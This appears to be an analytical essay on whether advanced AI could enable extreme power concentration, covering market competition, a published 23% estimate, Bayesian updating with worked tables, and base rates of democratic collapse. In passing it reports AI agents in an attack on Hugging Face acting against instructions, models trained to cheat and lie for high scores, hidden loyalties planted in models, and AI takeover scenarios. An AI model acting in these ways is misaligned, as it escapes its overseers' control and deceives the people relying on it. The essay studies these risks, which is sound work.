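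This is good evidence that a democracy can recover from a period in which a few businessmen have too much power. But the recovery was slow. The court broke up Standard Oil 41 years after Rockefeller founded it. The recovery also relied on voters, strikers and officials whose cooperation the economy still needed, and an economy that runs on AI may not need it.

### Could AI end the state's dependence on labour?

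Dean Ball's main concern is the loss of that leverage. He helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and in June 2026 announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In the team's first essay, published on 20 August, he gives his personal views and calls concentration of power the largest and most serious long-term risk from AI.

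In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) starts from the same premise as Forethought and Kulveit et al., that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He argues that if AI ended that dependence, power might "no longer require a society-wide bargain".

Like Hadshar, Ball thinks people could lose their power while still voting, so the midterms of November 2026 would not reassure him much. Those elections showed that voters can still remove a president's party from Congress, but they were held while the government still depended on human soldiers and taxpayers.

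The two accounts differ over Krugman's imaginary 1950s. Krugman credits the taxes and regulations of that era with keeping the rich in check. On Ball's account, those institutions came from a bargain with people the state needed, at a time when the US had a conscript army and strong unions, so AI that could replace workers and soldiers would weaken the institutions even if they were strong when it arrived. Better taxes and antitrust enforcement could do much to keep AI's benefits widely shared if Krugman is right, but if Ball is right, they would help only while people had some means of defending them.

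Ball argues about what could happen in the future and offers no evidence that it has begun. He hedges the central steps of his argument with "may" and "could", gives no date, and cites no contract or executive order as an example. The only recent event he cites is the attack on Hugging Face, which he uses to show that AI agents can act in ways nobody authorised. He works for OpenAI, and his description of the danger is mostly about the state. He says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, but he doesn't explain how one might come to do so.

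He also thinks power can be spread too widely, as it would be if any individual could use AI to kill thousands of people. He prefers the approach of America's founders, who set ambitious people and institutions against each other so that none could dominate. On this view, an event that removed one of several rivals would be more worrying than one that strengthened them all.

### Can ordinary influence become something new?

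The ordinary explanation and Ball's can both be right if companies and officials use old methods to get new kinds of power. Nobody can order an army to adopt AI without first holding an office, winning a contract or persuading someone who has. In Forethought's scenarios, too, a government buys the equipment that later turns against it. So campaign donations and contracts might be the first steps towards an AI-enabled coup even though they don't look new.

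Michael Pascoe (2026), in *Merchants have become princes*, summarises a related argument by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. O'Reilly thinks that merchants were safer holders of power than princes because markets disciplined them, but that technology companies are escaping that discipline and becoming princes themselves. If he is right, ordinary commercial success has produced a kind of power that is no longer commercial.

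Any influence could be a first step toward a coup, so this explanation could turn every political donation into evidence of one. It is more informative when it specifies what a company must gain through its influence. Cheap electricity and faster permits make an AI company richer, but they would do the same for a steelmaker. An exemption from safety audits, a position as the army's only AI supplier, or a say in whose orders that AI obeys would be much closer to what Forethought fears.

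By that standard, few of the six events look like first steps. Leading the Future's campaign against state laws is one candidate, because some of those laws make companies disclose how they test their models, and hidden loyalties would be easier to build into models if companies did not have to tell outsiders about the tests. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" is a stronger candidate, because it would settle who decides what military AI may do. Both are ordinary uses of money and public office that did not require advanced AI, but the rules they target will matter more as AI improves.

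The influence would also have to last until the technology was ready. A company that expects AI to replace soldiers in ten years will need influence that lasts longer than one president's goodwill. Musk spent more than anyone else on the 2024 election, but he was feuding with Trump by June 2025.

### How concentrated is the AI market?

A company's ordinary influence would be far more dangerous if it had much better AI than everyone else. Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in the New York Times in February 2026 that no company had such a lead. The Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong* summarises his argument. RealClearMarkets' *It's Good That Competition In the AI Space Is Brutal* (2026) quotes his view that the leading edge of AI has become "fiercely competitive" instead of consolidating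 as many other industries have.

Furman's best evidence is that customers can easily switch. OpenAI has kept its standard subscription at $20 a month for three years while greatly improving the product. An analysis he cites in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) found that the price of performance equal to GPT-4 had fallen by roughly 70% a year, from $20 to 40 cents per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Employees also move freely between the leading companies and take their knowledge with them.

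These prices show how quickly a given ability becomes cheap. They are weaker evidence about who has the newest abilities, which could help someone seize power if no one else had them. A company could sell last year's model for almost nothing while keeping its newest one for itself.

In December 2025 the economics writer Noah Smith was closer to Furman's view, and wondered whether AI would become a vital business with thin profits, like airlines. Four months later, in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he thought OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the business and that Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. He expected cybersecurity to strengthen the two leaders, because if attackers have an excellent model, defenders must pay for one at least as good. He thought the same contest could spread to lawsuits, financial trading and advertising. He feared that in the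 extreme case a small number of people could end up "holding all the power in the world".

Smith acknowledged that rivals might catch up if progress slowed. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. But Google and Meta were not far behind when Epoch AI compared models in June. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 161 and the best from Google and Meta about 155, with overlapping margins of error.

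The 17 models that led Epoch's index between March 2023 and June 2026 stayed ahead for a median of about seven weeks, though GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. These figures slightly overstate competition because the index counts models, not companies. For example, OpenAI's o1 overtook its own o1-mini in December 2024, and the two led for a combined 194 days. Epoch also counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader.

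Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another source of competition. A company cannot take them back once it has published them, so they protect customers against being cut off. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, compared with three months in its previous study. The gap in scores was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

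Four months is probably an underestimate. Epoch counts an open model as caught up if its score is not clearly worse, and the gap grows to six months if the open model has to score higher. Developers may also tune open models to do well on public tests. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October 2026. None of these comparisons includes models that companies keep to themselves.

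Even so, a model that is half a year old can be very capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Epoch found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Dangerous hacking ability is therefore not confined to two American companies, which eases the concern about exclusive access but puts almost everyone who uses a browser at greater risk.

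A lead of four to seven months doesn't give anyone control of a country today. It could matter much more if AI sped up its own development, because models released a few months apart would then differ greatly in ability. Newcomers would also struggle to afford to build leading models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

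Competition between models can coexist with concentration elsewhere in the industry. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the largest technology companies are using their existing market power to dominate AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* replies that after several years of investigations nobody has demonstrated lasting market power or harm to competition. The second view fits the evidence on models better so far, but it is less convincing for chips, where Nvidia is involved in almost every stage of the largest projects. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also now rents an entire data centre to Anthropic, which hints at the cooperation that Kurz describes.

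Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one of their executives to take control. It protects less against a head of state, because government officials can buy from another supplier when one refuses their terms, as they did after Anthropic refused.

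## How far should these events change a probability estimate?

The events of 2024 to 2026 should change most people's estimates by less than a long list of them suggests. If someone started at 10% and then saw five events that each counted modestly in favour of extreme power concentration, treating the five as independent would raise the estimate to 46%. If most of them had the same cause, it should rise to only about 18%. The size of the change also depends on which route to power concentration each event makes more likely, how far people already expected it, and what went well in the same years.

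### The 23% estimate

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong and in the newsletter of Forethought, which published the report on AI-enabled coups, but the probabilities are one person's estimates.

These estimates assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century. They also assume that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Doubting either assumption lowers the overall risk estimate. For example, someone might give superintelligence an 80% chance, and alignment a 50% chance if superintelligence arrives. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 by 0.23, the estimate if both assumptions hold, gives about 9%. The other 91% includes bad outcomes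 too, such as AI taking power for itself.

The limit of 25 people is also strict. Some researchers worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power, and the chance of that must be at least as high as the chance with a limit of 25.

Heads of government play a part in most of the 23%. nonplus gives the highest probabilities to two routes. In one, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, which leaves about 15% for everything else. nonplus puts the company-only figure so low mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and step in. The Commerce Department showed how a government could do this in June 2026, when a single letter from the department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest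 models.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a reason to worry more about companies. She expects people to need AI for protection against other people's AI, as software developers already do when they look for flaws in their code. Later they might need it to catch fraud, filter propaganda and monitor drones, and every country's army might come to depend on it. A government would then struggle to shut down the company that supplied its defences. In June 2026, when Cotra wrote, the top companies were within a few months of each other, so a government could still have switched supplier. Switching might become impossible after an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that one company gets far ahead.

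The 23% comes partly from gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model breaks a route into steps and multiplies their probabilities. With invented numbers, a company might have a 40% chance of getting far ahead, its leader a 25% chance of trying to exploit that lead to take control, and the government a 30% chance of failing to stop the attempt, which multiply to 3%. This lets readers disagree about one step. Someone who thought the government had a 60% chance of failing would double the result to 6%. But every number is still a personal judgment, and nonplus warns that the ranges are wide.

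Some critics think such figures look more exact than they are. *We're all going to die?*, a post on the political scientist Seva Gunitsky's blog Hegemon, notes that lottery odds come from a known distribution, whereas an unprecedented disaster has no past cases from which to calculate its probability. A percentage for such a disaster can therefore only express how confident someone feels. The post accepts these percentages as long as readers understand this. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more hostile to them and calls for closer scrutiny of the pathways and assumptions behind the numbers.

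The 23% estimate partly meets that demand because it separates the routes. Even a subjective number is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who says the risk was 10% in 2024 and 50% in 2026 is implying that the evidence in between was nine times as probable in a world heading for extreme power concentration as in one that was not. Other people can then ask which events could justify that ratio.

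### Events that researchers have cited

Comparing the probabilities someone gave before and after an event would best show how much it mattered to them. A rise from 20% to 30%, for instance, implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. But researchers often cite an event without giving both numbers.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover as high as 50% if developers take no significant extra precautions. He argues that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the AI agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He also relies on other evidence, including findings that training produces models that cheat and lie to get high scores, so readers cannot tell from the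 50% figure how much the attack raised his estimate.

His estimate also concerns a different danger. OpenAI's agents were acting against their instructions, so the attack is evidence about whether people can control AI at all. The attack might even lower the chance that a few people control the future, because they could not do so with AI that disobeyed them. The 23% estimate assumes that this problem has been solved, so the attack should barely change it, however much it changes someone's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

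Stead and Hobbs describe the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as "a warning shot". The dispute is more directly relevant, since it was about who decides how the armed forces use AI. But calling it a warning doesn't establish how far it should change a probability estimate, because a warning can be worth heeding whether it raises the probability of a disaster from 10% to 11% or to 40%.

The better-known figures are for AI destroying humanity, not for power concentration. *We're all going to die?* lists 10% from Anthropic's head of alignment science, 10% to 20% from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei. It would be a basic mistake to cite Amodei's range as his estimate of the risk of power concentration, even though he worries about both.

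### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. It uses odds because they make the arithmetic easier. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that the claim is true for every nine that it is false. The rule for taking account of an event is:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Suppose that in early 2024 someone gave extreme power concentration a 10% chance. Their government then tried to ban a company that refused to let the armed forces use its AI for mass surveillance. They think such an attempt had a 15% chance of happening in a world heading for extreme power concentration and a 10% chance in any other world. The likelihood ratio is 15/10, or 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of about 14%.

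| What the person takes into account | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
| One event with a ratio of 1.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Five such events, treated as independent | 7.6 | 46% |
| The same five events with a shared cause | 2 | 18% |
| The five with a shared cause, and two contrary events at 0.8 each | 1.28 | 12% |

The 46% figure comes from multiplying five factors of 1.5 together. This is correct only if learning of one event would not make the others any more likely, both when the person assumes that the world is heading for extreme power concentration and when they assume that it is not.

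Political events are rarely independent of each other. Trump's victory in 2024 contributed to the firing of inspectors general, the creation of DOGE, the new terms for the Gulf states and the dispute with Anthropic. Anyone who knew he had won, and had already seen the first of these, should have been less surprised by the rest. So the first event might keep its full ratio of 1.5, while the others have ratios of about 1.15, 1.08, 1.05 and 1.02. The product of the five ratios is about 2.

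The two contrary events could be a court ruling against the ban and an election that the president's party loses. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and now argue that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Suppose an opposition victory has a 60% chance in a world heading for extreme power concentration and a 75% chance in any other. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8. It is this close to 1 because the president's party often loses midterm elections, and because a later president or another country could still gain too much power.

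People who agreed about every event could still reach very different estimates. The final ratio of 1.28 would move one person from 1% to about 1.3% and another from 40% to 46%. They would disagree mostly because they have different beliefs about future AI, which political news can do little to settle.

### Why the route matters

An event can make one route more likely without affecting the others. For example, if the 23% estimate is split into two routes that can't both happen, with 8% for company leaders acting alone and 15% for everything else, the chance of neither is 77%.

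Suppose we discover that one company has moved a year ahead of its rivals and hidden its progress from the government, and that this discovery is 1.5 times as likely on the company route as it is otherwise. Multiplying only the 8% by 1.5 gives 12%. The three probabilities then add up to 104%, so we divide each by 1.04 to bring the sum back to 100%. The total risk rises from 23% to 26%. Mistakenly applying 1.5 to the whole 23%, then rescaling in the same way, would give 31%.

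Other events make one route more likely and another less likely. For example, a court ruling that an AI company can refuse almost any government demand could be 1.5 times as likely on the company route but 0.75 times as likely on the routes that mostly involve heads of government.

| | Before | Company secretly gets far ahead | Court frees companies from government demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader acting alone | 8% | 11.5% | 12% |
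| All other routes | 15% | 14.4% | 11.2% |
| No extreme power concentration | 77% | 74% | 76.8% |
| Total risk | 23% | 26% | 23% |

In the last column, the ruling leaves the total unchanged but makes a company leader the larger threat, which might call for quite different laws. Someone who looked only at the total would think the ruling didn't matter.

The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models probably made it look less likely that a company will use AI to concentrate power, and more likely that a government will control the best AI.

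Most of the events that writers cite happened in Washington, so they are mainly relevant to the route where a democratic leader joins forces with an AI company. They give much less information about the route where an autocracy overtakes the democracies, which is also one of nonplus's two largest. More relevant events for that route include the 2026 rule changes that made it easier to sell American chips to China and the United Arab Emirates, and any sign that Chinese developers were catching up.

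### Four common errors

People often treat events they already expected, such as lobbying by a rich industry, as new evidence. Someone who worried about AI companies in early 2024 presumably expected them to spend more on elections as they grew, so their estimate already reflected that. If they raise the estimate with each new donation, they count the same expectation repeatedly.

An event is a good reason to raise an estimate only if its absence would have been a reason to lower it. Suppose a large lobbying campaign was 90% likely in a world heading for extreme power concentration and 60% likely otherwise. The ratio is 1.5, so the campaign raises an estimate from 10% to 14%. Without a campaign, the estimate should have fallen below 3%. The campaign was likely in either case, so seeing it changes the estimate less than its absence would have.

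It is also easy to choose only alarming events. Journalists report that a president has dismissed the officials who audit his government, but they seldom report that soldiers stayed in their barracks for another year. Most of the writers who cited these events wanted to show who gains from AI policy, so they had no reason to look for reassuring ones. In the same years, however, the Senate voted almost unanimously against blocking state AI laws, and two attorneys general won concessions from OpenAI.

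Counting only the alarming events, or only the reassuring ones, can greatly distort an estimate. Suppose five independent events each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and five others each have a ratio of two thirds. Together they cancel, so an estimate of 10% should stay at 10%. A person who started at 10% and heard only about the five alarming events would reach 46%, while hearing only about the five reassuring ones would take the same person down to about 1.4%.

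One remedy is to choose a category of events before looking at the results. Someone interested in courts could examine every federal ruling in 2026 on the government's treatment of AI companies. That would include both Judge Lin's decision for Anthropic and the D.C. Circuit's decision against it, regardless of which got more news coverage.

Double counting, the error behind the 46% in the worked example, can be harder to spot in other cases. In 2025 four organisations lowered their ratings of American democracy. They were all judging much the same conduct by the same administration, so the ratings are not four independent pieces of evidence. They also add little for someone who has already taken account of the dismissals and the withheld money, though the experts' judgment is new information for someone who doesn't know how serious those events were.

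The same problem affects anyone who uses a published estimate as a prior. The 23% figure appeared on 26 November 2026, when its author could already have known about the Gulf deals, the dispute with Anthropic and the midterm results. A reader who starts from 23% and multiplies by ratios for those events will probably count them twice. The calculation should start from an estimate made before the events, or at least from an attempt to reconstruct one.

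The last error is to confuse an event's importance with its weight as evidence. An event can greatly increase a danger and still be a poor reason to change an estimate if it was almost certain to happen. Suppose a court ruling would double the risk, and everyone gives the ruling a 90% chance. A careful person who estimates the risk at 10% has already allowed for most of that effect. If the ruling comes, their estimate should rise only to about 10.5%, because the 10% was a weighted average of 10.5% with the ruling and 5.3% without it.

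The Supreme Court's decision on dismissing regulators may be a real example. It changed who controls dozens of agencies, but many lawyers expected Trump to win. The Court had been moving toward that result for years and had let him remove several officials while their cases continued.

An event can also be strong evidence without doing much harm. If auditors found a secret loyalty to a company's chief executive in an AI model that an army was about to buy, they might remove the loyalty before it harmed anyone. But such a discovery would be far more likely if people were preparing to seize power than if they were not. If it were nine times as likely, it would raise the estimated probability of such preparations from 10% to 50%.

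### How often rich democracies fall

Base rates provide a starting point that depends less on personal judgment. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, of which about half succeeded. Hardly any took place in rich, long-established democracies.

Late one evening in December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Protesters and parliamentary staff blocked the soldiers, many of whom were reluctant to force them aside. Lawmakers got past the troops, some by climbing fences, and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

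Democracies also rarely collapse by other means. The political scientist Adam Przeworski found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was roughly $14,000 in today's money. Between 1951 and 1990, more than 30 democracies had incomes above that level, and together they lasted more than 700 years without collapsing.

A record of no collapses in 700 years does not mean that the risk is zero. One common method, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, which gives a risk of about 0.14% a year. A more cautious method gives an upper limit of about 0.43% a year, above which a record with no collapses would be very surprising.

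| Yearly risk for one country | Over ten years | From 2027 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 0.43% | 4% | 27% |

The true figure could be even higher, because the 700 years are not independent. Most of these democracies were allies during the Cold War, and whatever protected one probably protected the others. Later cases also weaken the record. Turkey and Hungary both passed Argentina's old income level, and V-Dem stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in the late 2010s. In both countries an elected leader weakened the courts and the press over many years, without a military takeover.

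The United States may also belong in a riskier comparison group than rich democracies in general, which are very safe. It is much richer than any democracy that has collapsed, but its V-Dem score fell exceptionally steeply in 2025. Rich democracies that have just declined so sharply are probably less safe than others, but there are too few of them to calculate a rate.

None of these figures is a base rate for extreme power concentration. When a democracy falls, its new rulers control one country, and they still face foreign rivals, economic limits and their own deaths. No group of fewer than 25 people has ever controlled the whole world, and nobody knows how many chances there have been for that to happen. An autocracy also wouldn't need to overthrow a democracy to overtake it in AI, so the survival of rich democracies is the wrong comparison for that route.

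### Do past rates apply once AI replaces people?

Past rates are a good guide only if whatever kept democracies safe continues to work. *Against Against Handover*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes that safety mainly to rulers' need for workers and soldiers, as does Forethought. If AI did both jobs, a long record of stability would give little reassurance, because rulers depended on people throughout that period.

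Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, credits the philosopher David Hume with the idea that rulers have "nothing to support them but [popular] opinion". Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies that profit from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public attitudes that might otherwise slow them down.

Breakthrough Journal disputes how new the danger is. Its contributors admit that they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than either alarmed or dismissive people admit, and less sweeping measures are enough to deal with them. That favours adjusting the historical rates only modestly. This is a reasonable starting point for most technologies, but it is much less convincing for a machine that could do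 a soldier's job and would not be free, as a soldier is, to refuse orders.

Research on dictators gives some support to both sides. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes an old problem that he and the security expert Bruce Schneier have examined. A dictator needs capable subordinates, but the most capable generals are also the best placed to overthrow him, so he often appoints loyal fools and his government performs badly. To avoid this problem, he could use AI to watch officials more closely, for example by noticing changes in their spending or meetings, or to replace them.

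Gunitsky is sceptical that this would go smoothly. He begins with a fable by the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which a suspicious king has his court killed and merges with his capital, but his own dreams then plot against him. A ruler who relied on AI would similarly have to trust it. But that risk to the ruler protects people only while AI is unreliable. The 23% estimate assumes that AI does what its controllers intend, and a ruler would have much less to fear from such a system than from his generals.

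South Korea's six hours of martial law in 2024 showed that a rich democracy can defeat an illegal order from its own president. But the outcome depended partly on soldiers who were reluctant to use force against the people in front of them. Obedient robots given the same order might have kept lawmakers out and prevented the vote to lift martial law. The case is therefore good news for 2040 only if armies still need people then.

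*Against Against Handover* adds that time favours the dictator, since he has to win only once and defenders of freedom have to win every time. This is correct if the yearly risk stays the same. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. But the yearly risk might fall if armies bought only AI systems that refused illegal orders, and courts and legislatures could check that they did. It could also rise. If AI made the historical rate of 0.14% a year ten times as high, the risk to one rich democracy over ten years would be about 13%.

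In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar questions whether courts can act quickly enough. They took four weeks to suspend most of the ban on Anthropic, which was fast by legal standards but would be a long time if AI were changing from day to day.

A sensible compromise is to use historical rates for the years in which governments still depend on people, and to rely more on judgment about AI after that. The events of 2024 to 2026 all belong to the earlier period, and they are fairly good evidence about whether courts, voters and officials can restrain a leader who needs human help. Evidence about the later period would have to come from AI systems, for example from testing whether military systems refuse an illegal order from their commander.
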